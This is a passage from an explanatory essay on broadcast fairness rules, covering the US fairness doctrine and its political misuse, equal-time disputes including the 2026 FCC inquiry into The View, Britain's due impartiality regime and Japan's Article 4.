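Under the personal attack rule, an owner could at least predict that an attack would require roughly one reply. The general duty to present contrasting views set no such predictable requirement. An example with invented figures shows why this mattered. Suppose a station earns 100 an hour from music, 150 from a partisan talk show and 40 from the programme that balances it, which fewer people want to hear. Let b be the hours of balance required for each partisan hour. Each hour of the talk show, with its balance, then takes up 1 + b hours and earns 150 + 40b, while music would earn 100(1 + b) in the same time.

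| Hours of balance per partisan hour (b) | Talk show plus balance | Music in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 150 |
| 0.83 | 183 | 183 |
| 1 | 190 | 200 |

The show makes 50 more than music, and each hour of balance loses 60, so the station drops the show once b passes 50/60, or about 0.83. Listeners then hear neither side, because the balancing programme disappears too.

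The FCC never fixed b. The writer David Foster Wallace, whom Pienkny quotes, thought that a station airing a three-hour partisan show had to air another three hours from the other side, which would make b equal to 1. The 1949 report doesn't require that. A station could argue that its ordinary news coverage supplied most of the balance, which would bring b close to zero. A station owner could only guess at b, and a wrong guess meant dealing with lawyers. Proposals for politically neutral AI assistants face the same difficulty of saying how much balance is enough.

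Defending against a complaint could be expensive even for a station that had done nothing wrong. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) describes a complaint filed in September 1971 against KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, over its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The station responded three times. The FCC sent investigators for four days in June 1972, asked for more information in December, and cleared the station in May 1973, after 20 months. KREM had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and 481 hours of its managers' and journalists' time, in a city where all three television stations together had reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a prize-winning documentary on private pensions. The FCC ruled against the network, an appeals court reversed the ruling, and the case ended as moot because Congress had passed a pension law.

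These costs lower the break-even point. If lawyers and paperwork add an expected 10 to the cost of each partisan hour, the station drops the show once b reaches 0.67 instead of 0.83. If they add 50, it drops the show even if it owes no balance.

The first duty required stations to cover public issues, so in principle a station could not avoid the second duty, balance, by playing music all day. In practice it could, because the FCC rarely enforced the first duty. A 1979 study by the legal scholar Bill Chamberlin, which the FCC cited, found that the agency had only once upheld a complaint that a station had neglected an issue. The complaints that stations lost were about balance, so the safest course for a station was to avoid public issues.

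Some of the best evidence that the fairness doctrine put pressure on stations comes from its supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped activists get airtime, told the FCC how an anti-nuclear coalition had won free advertising in a dispute over nuclear dumping. The stations offered a talk show, but the coalition insisted on spots it had produced itself and made clear that it would otherwise challenge their licences at renewal. The stations gave in. The Center explained that fighting such a challenge cost much more than complying.

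### The campaign against right-wing radio

The FCC hardly enforced the doctrine in its first 14 years, and partisan radio flourished. The big networks had turned to television, and many independent stations needed money and would sell time to almost anyone. Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher from New Jersey, was on two stations in 1957 and more than 475 in 1964. About a dozen conservative broadcasters were each on a hundred stations or more.

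The next episode is the best-documented case of politicians using the doctrine against their opponents. The historian Paul Matzko describes it in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation and with which he is affiliated. He calls it one of the most successful censorship campaigns in American history.

In 1961 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, asked the leaders of the United Automobile Workers for ideas about dealing with right-wing radio. Walter, Roy and Victor Reuther sent him a 24-page plan, the Reuther memorandum. It proposed using tax audits to frighten off donors and the fairness doctrine to force stations to balance conservative programmes with friendlier ones. The administration tried both. The attorney general's office gave the Internal Revenue Service a list of 18 conservative groups and broadcasts to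 check, and several programmes lost their tax-exempt status. In an Oval Office recording from August 1963, President Kennedy said that the FCC "ought to be able to do something" about *Life Line*, one of the largest conservative shows.

By then Kennedy had appointed a new FCC chairman, William Henry, and told him it was "important that stations be kept fair". In July 1963 Henry announced that the FCC would take fairness more seriously. Meanwhile, the White House secretly organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which demanded reply time from stations that had aired attacks on the test-ban treaty. When a station in Cullman, Alabama, offered to sell the committee time, the FCC ruled that stations must give free reply time to anyone who could not pay.

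If the Cullman ruling means the balancing hour earns nothing instead of 40, the station in the example drops its partisan show at a b of 0.5. A poor station that depended on selling time to preachers lost money directly on every free reply.

In the summer of 1964 Wayne Phillips, a Democratic operative, ran a similar operation to help Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign. He reported to the Democratic National Committee that it had won 1,700 free broadcasts, but he thought its success in "inhibiting the political activity" of right-wing broadcasters mattered even more. The party stopped after Johnson's landslide, but the National Council of Churches and other liberal groups carried on. McIntire's programme lost 54 percent of its stations, falling from 398 in 1965 to 183 in 1967, and most other conservative shows lost between a third and a half of theirs.

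The documents leave little doubt that the White House meant to silence its critics. The size of the effect is less certain. Phillips was reporting to his employers and had good reason to exaggerate. The steepest fall in McIntire's stations came after the 1964 campaign had ended, so the churches and the FCC contributed to it as well as the party. Tax audits were cutting the broadcasters' income in the same years.

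Writers outside Cato tell broadly the same story. The publisher's summary of Heather Hendershot's *What's Fair on the Air?* attributes the decline of four leading broadcasters to the Internal Revenue Service, the fairness doctrine and competition from a more effective conservative movement. Hendershot, a media historian, regards the doctrine as the most powerful weapon used against them, according to MIT Comparative Media Studies. Decades earlier, Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, had traced the *Red Lion* case to the 1964 election in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975).

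Richard Nixon's aides learned from the Kennedy example. Jeb Magruder, who admired how the Kennedy White House had used its power, proposed monitoring the networks to file official complaints with the FCC. The threat alone did much to make the networks more cooperative. After meeting their heads in 1970, Charles Colson described them as "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". Within a decade of the FCC beginning to enforce the doctrine, both parties had used it against critical broadcasters.

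### The case for the doctrine

The doctrine's defenders describe it differently. Pickard considers the first duty, to cover controversial public issues, the important half, though the public has mostly forgotten it. That duty treated the audience as having a right to hear about public issues, whether or not the coverage suited the owner. Steven Simmons, whose 1978 history Pickard ranks among the most authoritative, also described a duty of "reasonable attention" to controversial issues alongside the duty to air contrasting sides. In this view, the doctrine gave ordinary people a way to challenge a station that shut them out. Pickard counts the removal of WLBT's owners among its achievements, although viewers there also needed years of litigation against the FCC.

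The record of who used the doctrine supports part of this defence. In 1967 the FCC decided that cigarette advertisements presented one side of a controversial issue, so stations that carried them had to give free time to anti-smoking messages. This is hard to reconcile with Samples and Matzko's statement that in the 1960s the enhanced rules "were without exception enforced" against stations with conservative programmes, unless the statement refers only to political talk. Conservatives used the doctrine too. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, told the FCC that without it her side would not have got even its "measly five percent" of coverage.

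Schlafly, the anti-smoking groups and the Democratic campaign of 1964 all benefited because a complaint cost the sender very little and could cost the station a great deal. That helped outsiders get on the air, and it also helped presidents, who were better organised than most outsiders. Simply repealing the free-reply rule would have weakened both outsiders and presidents.

Broadcasters rarely lost their licences. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of a station near Philadelphia that McIntire controlled, citing fairness violations among its reasons. An appeals court upheld the refusal on other grounds, and the station closed in 1973. McIntire is reportedly the only broadcaster to have lost a licence directly over the doctrine. A penalty this large can deter even when it is rare, as in the ABC dispute, though supporters of the doctrine took its rarity as proof that owners had little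 to fear.

### Repeal

Two Supreme Court decisions gave opponents of the fairness doctrine grounds to challenge it. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers, reasoning that editors would avoid controversy to escape the obligation. The same reasoning applied to radio. In 1984 the Court wrote that it might rethink the separate rules for broadcasting if Congress or the FCC signalled that technology had advanced. Mark Fowler, Ronald Reagan's FCC chairman, wanted to send that signal.

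In its 1985 report, the FCC turned against the doctrine, arguing that cable and the growing number of stations gave the public enough variety and that the doctrine reduced discussion of public issues. It considered enforcing the first duty more strictly, which would have stopped stations from avoiding public issues by playing music, but rejected the idea because it would have involved officials more deeply in newsroom decisions.

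Much of the evidence for the chilling effect consisted of individual cases from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. The commission did not measure how many programmes stations had dropped. The KREM figures and the activists' own accounts of bargaining are still convincing evidence of why an owner might avoid controversy, but they are little evidence of how often owners did so.

The FCC left the decision to Congress, partly because it was unsure whether a 1959 amendment to the Communications Act had made the doctrine law. In 1986 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the amendment allowed the doctrine but did not require it. Judges Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia formed the majority. Congress responded in June 1987 by passing a bill to write the doctrine into law, with support from conservatives such as Newt Gingrich, but Reagan vetoed it.

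On August 4, 1987, the FCC abolished the doctrine while deciding a complaint against WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York. The FCC had found three years earlier that WTVH had violated the doctrine, but it now declined to punish the station because it considered the doctrine unconstitutional. Dennis Patrick, who had succeeded Fowler, told Poynter (2025) that an aide warned him at the meeting room door that he would have "hell to pay".

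Liberals tried to revive the doctrine in 1991, under threat of another veto, and again after Bill Clinton's election in 1992. By then conservative talk radio had become popular, and its hosts campaigned against the doctrine, although conservatives such as Schlafly had valued it. In 2007 the House of Representatives voted 309 to 115 to bar the FCC from spending money to enforce the doctrine, which the agency had abandoned 20 years earlier. The FCC deleted the text from its regulations in 2011.

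The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. The Regulatory Review's *Revisiting Broadcast Fairness* (2025) presents a debate over whether it should. The legal scholar Richard Pierce, who prompted the debate, questions whether the ruling's principle still makes sense now that so much viewing happens online.

### Did the doctrine hold partisan radio back?

The doctrine did little before 1963, when nobody enforced it. In *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970*, Engist, Matzko and Merkus (2024) used old station lists to map where the programmes of McIntire, Hargis and Clarence Manion aired, then compared how counties voted before and after one of the shows arrived. Republican candidates for the House gained almost two percentage points on average, according to *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), a summary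 of the study by the data archive ICPSR.

Stations chose whether to carry these shows, and some may have added them because local opinion was already moving right. Election results from before a show arrived give little sign of such a shift, which makes that less likely. But Matzko is a co-author, so the study isn't an independent check on his history. In a Cato Institute blog post, he describes a rise of about 3 percent within two congressional elections, which later partly wore off. He attributes the fading both to other counties catching up and to the government's campaign. The study measures the shows' effect on votes and can't separate those two explanations.

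Partisan radio grew under the doctrine, shrank after enforcement began and took off again after repeal. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) examined how repeal affected the formats that stations chose. They found a clear break in the trend around 1987, when news, talk and other informational formats began to rise relative to the rest. They read this as evidence that the doctrine had discouraged controversial speech.

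That is good evidence against the claim that the doctrine increased the amount of public discussion. It does not test the second duty, because three hours of Rush Limbaugh and three hours of debate both count as talk, so a count of formats cannot show whether listeners heard more than one side.

In a June 2025 working paper, Pienkny reports that the number of talk stations in his data rose from 127 to 633 in the decade after repeal. Between 1987 and 1998 the audience for talk radio grew by more than 38 percent, compared with 4 percent for all other radio. Nearly all of the new political talk was conservative.

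To measure its effect on votes, he needed places where talk radio grew for reasons unrelated to local politics. He predicted each market's growth from talk's share of listening in 1980, since newcomers faced less competition where talk was rare. Each extra percentage point of talk listening in 1980 went with about half a point less growth by 1995. The method uses only the predicted part of the growth, so a station that added a conservative host because its listeners had become more conservative should not distort the result.

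The data cover 152 radio markets, whose 576 counties contain about two-thirds of the American population. Pienkny compared the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth to the quarter with the least. His estimates change with the number of other factors he controls for, so the range of estimates matters as much as the main figure.

| Election | Republican gain, percentage points | Range across models |
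|---|---|---|
| President | 4.1 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Senate | 3.9 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| House | 5.8 | 4.1 to 7.5 |

The gaps appear by 1992 and last for decades. The two groups of counties had voted alike before 1987, and predicted growth in pop and easy-listening stations has no such link with votes. Turnout barely changed, which suggests that talk radio changed minds more than it brought out existing Republicans. The House result is the weakest of the three because it depends on pooling the years. Only the 2002 election shows a statistically clear effect on its own.

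With the same method, Pienkny finds that deaths from suicide, alcohol and overdoses rose by 2.8 per 100,000 people, or about 12 percent, in the most exposed counties. He suggests that listeners lost trust in medicine. But counties with little talk radio in 1980 may have been heading for trouble in some way that his controls miss, and that trouble may also have moved votes, which is a reason for caution about his voting results. He does control for job losses to trade with China and Mexico, the most obvious possible cause.

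Xiong (2024), in *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He reasoned that people would hear more talk radio if they had long drives to work and few FM music stations to choose from. Before 1988, the Republican vote moved in parallel in counties with few and with many FM stations. After that, it rose faster in counties with few stations, but only where commutes were long. The pattern does not appear in zones where the government restricts radio transmission to protect scientific and military receivers. *Competing for Attention* finds higher support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020 in counties more exposed to Limbaugh's show.

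### Repeal or satellites?

Together these studies are strong evidence that conservative talk radio affected votes, but much weaker evidence about the repeal's effect. The repeal applied to the whole country on the same day, so no county kept the doctrine to serve as a comparison. Pienkny and Xiong instead compare places with more and less talk radio, and Xiong dates the change from Limbaugh's national launch in August 1988, a year after the repeal.

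Satellites had also made national talk shows cheaper to distribute. A local talk show needed a host, a producer, technicians and somebody to screen the calls. A station could buy a national show instead, but networks sent programmes one at a time over telephone lines that were expensive to rent. In the early 1980s satellites let them send several at once for much less. A small AM station that had lost its music listeners to FM's better sound could now fill three hours a day with Limbaugh.

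The timing somewhat favours the repeal as an explanation for talk radio's growth. The first satellite network for radio music began in 1981, yet the talk audience was flat or slightly falling for the five years before 1987 and jumped in 1988. But according to Matzko, enforcement had been weakening in stages since the Carter administration, so the repeal was a less sudden change than its date suggests. An unusually talented host also went national in 1988.

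It may be impossible, even in principle, to separate the effects of repeal and satellites. Suppose the partisan show in the earlier example earned only 90 an hour after the wages of a local team. The station would play music, with or without the doctrine. Satellites raise the show's earnings to 150, but if the owner expects to owe an hour of balance for each hour of talk, music still earns more over the two hours, 200 to 190. The owner switches to talk only when the cheaper show is available and the duty is gone. If either change were missing, the station would not have switched at all, so no percentage split between them would mean anything.

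## Equal-time and impartiality rules

The FCC could drop the fairness doctrine in 1987 because the doctrine was its own policy, but it could not drop the equal-time rule, which Congress had written into the Radio Act of 1927 and again into section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. Britain and Japan also have laws, dating from the 1950s, that require broadcasters to treat politics even-handedly. In the United States, the FCC decides whether a station has broken the rule, and its chairman no longer considers it independent of the president. In Britain, a regulator whose chair a minister appoints makes that decision, and in Japan the minister makes it directly.

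### Section 315 and its exemptions

Under Section 315, a station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime must offer an equal opportunity to every other candidate for that office. The time only has to be comparable. If the first candidate appeared free, the rivals also get free time, in a slot with a similar audience. The station notes the appearance in a public file, and rivals have a week to ask for time. The rule is much easier to apply than the fairness doctrine because nobody has to work out what the contrasting views are.

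The airtime a station may owe rises with the number of candidates. If six people are running in a primary and a talk show interviews one of them for eight minutes, the station may owe the other five a total of 40 minutes, which is most of an hour-long show, excluding advertisements.

In 1959 this became absurd. Lar Daly, a perennial fringe candidate who campaigned around Chicago in an Uncle Sam costume, asked for time because stations had shown the mayor, his opponent, in their news. The FCC agreed with him, as AEI's *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*, from a conservative think tank, recounts. Congress responded within months by exempting four kinds of programme, each of which has to be "bona fide", or genuine:

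1. newscasts
2. news interviews
3. news documentaries, if the candidate's appearance is incidental to the subject
4. on-the-spot coverage of news events, such as party conventions

The disputes since then have mostly been about the second exemption. In 1960 the FCC denied it to Jack Paar's *Tonight Show*. In 1980 its staff denied it to Phil Donahue's daytime talk show because most of the guests had little to do with the day's news, but the commission reversed that decision in 1984, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Other talk shows later received the exemption, including Jerry Springer's and, in 2003, Howard Stern's radio programme. By then an FCC official could no longer say which shows the rule still affected, the Reporters Committee noted in *All things not so equal*. In 2006 the FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles broadcasting, exempted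 the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* after Arnold Schwarzenegger appeared on it while running for re-election as governor of California.

### The notice of January 2026

On January 21, 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations to stop relying on the Leno ruling. Under the three-part test in its notice, a genuine news interview programme must be regularly scheduled, be controlled by the broadcaster or an independent producer, and have its guests and format chosen for newsworthiness "rather than partisan purposes". Each exemption covers only the programme for which it was requested, as that programme existed at the time of the request. The Bureau said the FCC had seen no evidence that any talk show then on the air would qualify, and it invited stations that wanted certainty to apply for a ruling.

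Much of this reading is sound. Congress left the scope of the exemptions to the FCC, and a staff decision about Leno's interviews can't exempt a whole genre, particularly when the full commission had ruled the other way on Paar. The notice also followed a complaint with some substance. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, had counted 31 Democratic and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*.

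An elected official who isn't running for office does not trigger section 315, however often he appears. During a primary, only rivals for the same party's nomination can claim time, so a Democrat's appearance does not entitle a Republican to any. The rule was never meant to balance a programme's guest list over a season. The fairness doctrine, which is no longer in force, came closer to requiring that.

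Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule*, reply that the FCC had long read the news-interview exemption broadly enough to include *The Tonight Show* and Stern, and that the notice changed that interpretation. They also object to unequal enforcement. The notice addresses television, where the hosts under attack are mostly liberal, and leaves out talk radio, which is mostly conservative. Carr, the FCC's chairman, told the trade publication Talkers that the rule does cover radio but that the FCC had seen no radio precedent "being misconstrued". This is hard to accept, because the Stern ruling is a radio precedent at least as generous as Leno's. A lawyer at the firm Wiley concluded in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) that the guidance would seem to apply equally to radio, and noted that it gives no factors for recognising a partisan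 purpose.

The comparison with radio has limits, because a host can praise one party for three hours a day without triggering the equal-time rule, as long as no candidate comes on the show. Talk radio can evade the rule only when it interviews candidates, and the FCC has not published a count of those interviews.

### The inquiry into *The View*

Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, appeared on ABC's *The View* on February 2, 2026, while he was seeking the Democratic nomination. Within days, according to Lawfare, Fox News quoted an anonymous FCC source as saying that "fake news is not getting a free pass anymore". The FCC opened an inquiry that month and wrote to KTRK, the Houston station ABC owns. Carr has presented the matter as one of missing paperwork. At a meeting in March, he pointed out that some ABC affiliates in Texas had filed the notice of Talarico's appearance (Media Confidential,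 *Opinions Flare As FCC Takes Action Over "The View" Segment*, 2026).

Unlike the shows that had only relied on Leno's exemption, *The View* got its own in 2002. The Media Bureau nevertheless ordered KTRK on March 26 to apply again. ABC and the station did so on May 7, and the FCC asked the public for comments. It received more than 77,000, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). ABC's main argument is that the commission settled the question more than two decades ago. The FCC's best answer is its notice's reference to a show "as it existed at the time", since a programme's hosts and practices can change a good deal in 24 years, but the same reasoning would leave every exemption open to challenge.

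The FCC will have to decide whether partisan purposes drive the show's bookings. NewsBusters, the Media Research Center's website, counted 128 liberal and 2 conservative guests who talked politics on the show during 2025 (*2025*, 2025). The labels are the group's own, and only 25 of the 128 were Democratic politicians, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from labelling alone. ABC says it invited J. D. Vance, Marco Rubio, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and other Trump allies over two seasons and that they all declined, according to the Miami Herald. The person who booked Talarico said the candidate's national attention and social media following made him newsworthy (quoted in TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*). Both sides can be right, because a producer may choose the most newsworthy Democrat every week and still never find a Republican willing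 to come.

*The View* changed its bookings without waiting for the outcome of the FCC inquiry. Semafor reported in July that the show had cut its candidate interviews since February (Tani, 2026, *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*). An account of the same report said the show had interviewed no Democrats in competitive races in that time (Cortright, 2026, *‘The View’ Holds Off Interviewing Democrats in Competitive Races*). CBS had already kept Stephen Colbert's interview with Talarico off its stations, but the interview drew 7.5 million views on YouTube (The Washington Times, 2026). The rule therefore left broadcast television with less politics in an election year, while Talarico still reached a large audience online.

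Colbert's interview could move because section 315 doesn't apply to cable channels or the internet. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, told the FCC that the law is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media and not in others. A court might still uphold it for broadcasters under *Red Lion*.

*ABC's The View Could Take a Serious Hit From the FCC* (Cassidy, 2026), published in July on the conservative site Townhall, said the FCC might strip the show of its exemption before the midterm elections. No decision had been publicly reported by early December. The law provides for five commissioners serving fixed terms, but the FCC now has only three, two of whom Trump nominated, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). Ars Technica's *Trump FCC asks public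 to comment* (2026) reports that Carr, the FCC chairman, has accepted the president's declaration that the agency is no longer independent. Carr also ordered the early review of ABC's licences, so the network had to consider both proceedings whenever a candidate's office called.

### Due impartiality in Britain

Britain's rule is broader than section 315 and applies all year. When Parliament ended the BBC's television monopoly with the Television Act 1954, many members feared that commercial owners would use the new channel for politics. The act therefore required "due impartiality" on matters of political or industrial controversy and current public policy, and set up a public body, the Independent Television Authority, to supervise the companies. The regulator has changed several times since, and Ofcom, which also regulates telecommunications, took over in 2003.

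The present rule, section 320 of the Communications Act 2003, forbids the owner of a service to broadcast its own views on political controversies. Television channels and national radio stations must also treat these controversies with due impartiality, while local radio has the lighter duty of not giving undue prominence to particular opinions. A broadcaster may achieve impartiality over a series of linked programmes rather than within each one.

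Ofcom's code defines "due" impartiality as impartiality adequate or appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. It does not require equal time for every view. A presenter may express strong opinions on air if the programme or series also gives other opinions a proper hearing, and the code requires a wide range of significant views on the largest controversies. Due impartiality is a vaguer standard than equal time, so its safeguards depend on how Ofcom applies it.

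When a viewer complains, Ofcom first decides whether the programme raises a real question under the code. Most complaints end there. If the programme does raise one, Ofcom asks the broadcaster for its comments, prepares a provisional view, lets the broadcaster respond and publishes a decision that sets out the programme, the arguments and the reasons. For most breaches, the published finding is the only penalty. For serious or repeated breaches, Ofcom can order the broadcaster to air Ofcom's findings, fine it or, as a last resort, revoke its licence. The broadcaster can ask the High Court to review the decision.

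In 2018, RT, the Russian state's English-language channel, broadcast seven programmes that Ofcom found had broken the UK's impartiality rules. Most were about Syria or the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Ofcom fined the channel £200,000. RT argued that this violated its freedom of expression, but lost in the High Court and then in the Court of Appeal. Ofcom revoked its licence only in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

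GB News, which launched in 2021, has tested the rule in domestic politics by broadcasting opinionated programmes, several of them presented by serving politicians. In March 2023, two Conservative MPs, Esther McVey and Philip Davies, interviewed the Conservative chancellor about his coming budget, and Ofcom found that the programme included too few opposing views. In February 2024, the channel broadcast an hour of audience questions to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ofcom decided that he had been able to promote his policies almost unchallenged shortly before an election, and fined the channel £100,000. GB News began a legal challenge to that finding and to a separate group of decisions.

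Those other decisions concerned politicians reading the news. The code says that no politician may be a newsreader, interviewer or reporter "in any news programmes" without an exceptional reason. In two editions of *State of the Nation* in 2023, the presenter, Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, gave viewers breaking news, including a jury's verdict against Donald Trump. Ofcom accepted that this was a current-affairs show but applied the news rules to those parts of it. On February 28, 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that Ofcom could not do this. She held that the law distinguishes news programmes from current-affairs programmes, and that one programme can't be both. She quashed Ofcom's findings against the two editions. Ofcom then withdrew three similar findings, dropped other investigations, and in May 2025 proposed to rewrite the code so that the ban would cover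 news in any type of programme.

Oddly, the ruling meant that a politician could now read out the headlines as long as the surrounding show counted as current affairs. But the system handled the case well. The regulator had published its reasoning, so the judge could find the error, and the regulator then obeyed the ruling and consulted the public about a new rule.

Ofcom is only partly independent of ministers. Licence fees from the industry pay for most of its work on broadcasting, which keeps it off the annual government budget, but the culture or technology secretary appoints its chair. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government wanted Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, as chair. An interview panel judged him unsuitable, ministers restarted the contest, and Dacre withdrew. The 2003 act also lets a minister direct Ofcom to keep particular material off the air. Margaret Thatcher's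 government used an earlier version of that power in 1988 to ban broadcasts of the voices of Sinn Féin politicians and others linked to paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland.

In the same year, the regulator showed its independence by refusing a request from the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, to delay *Death on the Rock*, a documentary about the army's killing of three IRA members in Gibraltar.

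### Japan's Article 4

Japan began with a similar arrangement. What is now Article 4 of the Broadcasting Act of 1950 requires broadcasters to be politically fair, report without distorting the facts, present disputed issues from as many angles as possible, and avoid harming public safety or good morals. Another article protects programmes from interference by anyone without legal authority. The American occupation insisted on an independent Radio Regulatory Commission, modelled on the FCC, to oversee these rules.

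Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952, and the government abolished the commission at the end of July. Its powers went to the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications and now belong to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Stations therefore get their licences, normally every five years, from a ruling-party minister on whom they also report.

For decades this mattered less, because officials treated the programme standards as an ethical code for broadcasters to apply to themselves. That changed in 1993, when the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost power for the first time since its foundation. Sadayoshi Tsubaki, the head of news at TV Asahi, told a private industry meeting that he had wanted coverage that would help bring in a non-LDP government. A newspaper published his remarks, parliament summoned him, and the ministry declared that it would be the final judge of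 political fairness. The ministry found that the station's programmes had not broken the law, but reprimanded the station anyway.

The usual tool since then has been "administrative guidance", a written warning with no legal force. A station can't easily challenge the warning in court because it isn't an order, or ignore it, because the ministry that issues it also renews the station's licence.

In May 2015 Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a single programme might be enough to show unfairness, whereas earlier ministers had looked at a station's output as a whole. On February 8, 2016 she told a parliamentary committee that she could not rule out ordering a station off the air if it repeatedly broke the fairness rule and ignored guidance. The law allows suspensions of up to three months, but no minister has ever used one for unfair programmes.

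Three well-known news presenters left their programmes that spring. Many journalists saw a connection, but the evidence doesn't establish one. Documents that an opposition politician released in 2023 are firmer evidence of political pressure. They describe an aide to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pressing officials in 2014 and 2015 to change how they interpreted fairness. The ministry confirmed that the documents were its own records, but Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, said that the passages about her were fabricated.

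The main defence of Japan's broadcasters is their own review body, the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization (BPO), which the public broadcaster NHK and the commercial stations set up in 2003. Its committees of outside lawyers, academics and writers examine complaints, publish opinions and expect stations to report back on what they have changed, but they can't fine anyone. In 2017 the BPO found that a programme on the Tokyo station MX had seriously breached broadcasting ethics by making unsupported claims about protesters in Okinawa, and the station dropped the show a few months later.

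The BPO has also criticised the government. In 2015 the ministry reprimanded NHK over a report on fraud that contained staged scenes. The BPO agreed that the report was seriously flawed, but it objected to the reprimand and to the LDP's summoning of broadcasters' executives. In a 2017 opinion on election coverage, it told stations that fairness was a matter of quality and did not require equal minutes for each candidate. Japanese stations had been cutting election coverage for fear of giving candidates unequal time, much as *The View* cut its interviews.

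In 2017 David Kaye, the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, recommended repealing Article 4 and creating an independent regulator. Abe's government considered repeal in 2018, but the broadcasters opposed it. They feared it would bring many partisan channels and, no doubt, new competitors. They accepted the duty to be fair but objected to having a minister judge it.

### Why some rules keep consent

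| | United States, section 315 | Britain, due impartiality | Japan, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | FCC commissioners and staff | Ofcom | The communications minister |
| Government's hold | The president names the commissioners and the chairman | A minister appoints the chair | Direct control |
| Usual result of a breach | An order to provide time, or a fine | A published finding | A written warning |
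| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the licence | Loss of the licence | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Appeal to a court | Yes, after a decision | Yes, after a decision | Difficult, because a warning isn't an order |

The wording of the rules explains little of the difference. "Politically fair" is about as vague as "due impartiality", and section 315, the American rule, is the most precise of the three, yet it was the one that led broadcasters to cancel interviews in 2026. Section 315 had not changed since Donahue and Leno interviewed candidates without much fuss, but a new chairman had changed how the FCC interpreted it.

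An independent enforcer therefore seems to matter most, and the other safeguards depend on it to some extent. The High Court could correct Ofcom's reasoning in the GB News case because Ofcom had published it. The FCC publishes reasons too, but its January notice doesn't make clear what would count as a partisan purpose, and telling a producer to apply and find out is little help when next week's guests have to be booked. Small penalties matter because they let a station risk being wrong. Ofcom can find that GB News broke the code and leave it on the air, and the channel can keep arguing its case. A Japanese warning looks even milder, but it comes from the official who will decide on the station's licence.

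Courts generally protect broadcasters only once there is a decision to review. The FCC had made no ruling on *The View* by the time the show cut its bookings, and the ministry in Tokyo has never issued a suspension order, which a station could challenge in court. Judges have little to overturn when an inquiry never ends or a threat is never carried out. That is why it was unusual and important that AliKhan was willing to act on the ABC review before the FCC had reached a decision.

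A comparison of three countries can't show which safeguard prevents governments from abusing impartiality rules, since Britain has all of the safeguards and also a large public broadcaster that influences the tone of the others. Ofcom also hasn't yet faced a government that badly wanted a broadcaster punished. If the interview panel had approved Paul Dacre as Ofcom's chair in 2021, the wording of the impartiality rule would have stayed the same.

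## How public broadcasters are founded, paid for and governed

The BBC had been on the air for more than 30 years before its first commercial rival, a television service, began in 1955. By then the BBC had largely settled what the British expected of broadcast news. Its founders kept it free of advertising and tried to keep it at a distance from ministers. A public broadcaster's independence from government depends on who appoints its leaders, who sets its income and who judges its work. Britain, Germany and the United States answered those questions very differently.

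### Britain: a company becomes a corporation

In 1922 the Post Office, which controlled wireless licences in Britain, had nearly a hundred applications to broadcast and wanted to avoid airwaves as crowded as America's. It persuaded the main makers of radio sets to form a single British Broadcasting Company, which started daily programmes that November. The manufacturers needed something for their customers to listen to. Listeners paid the Post Office ten shillings a year for a licence. The company got half of this and a royalty on each set sold.

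Many people built their own sets and avoided both payments. In 1923 a government committee under the MP Sir Frederick Sykes sought a better arrangement. It decided that a medium with so much potential power over public opinion should not belong to an unrestricted commercial monopoly, but it did not want ministers to run the service either. It rejected advertising and kept the licence fee. In March 1926 a second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, recommended that a public corporation replace the company and act as a trustee for the nation.

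The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) was founded on January 1, 1927 under a Royal Charter, a document that the monarch grants on ministers' advice. Ministers chose a charter over an act of Parliament because they did not want the BBC to seem controlled by politicians. But they appointed its five governors, and the Postmaster General could forbid it to broadcast any particular matter. He banned all controversial subjects until 1928.

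The General Strike of May 1926, between Crawford's report and the Charter, stopped most newspapers from printing for nine days, and the BBC became the main source of news. Winston Churchill, then chancellor, wanted to commandeer it. John Reith, who ran the company, argued against this, and the cabinet left him in charge. His bulletins reported statements from the unions as well as the government. But he let the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, speak to the nation, refused to let the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, do the same, and held back a peace appeal by the Archbishop of Canterbury for several days. Reith wrote in his diary that the government knew it could "trust us not to be really impartial".

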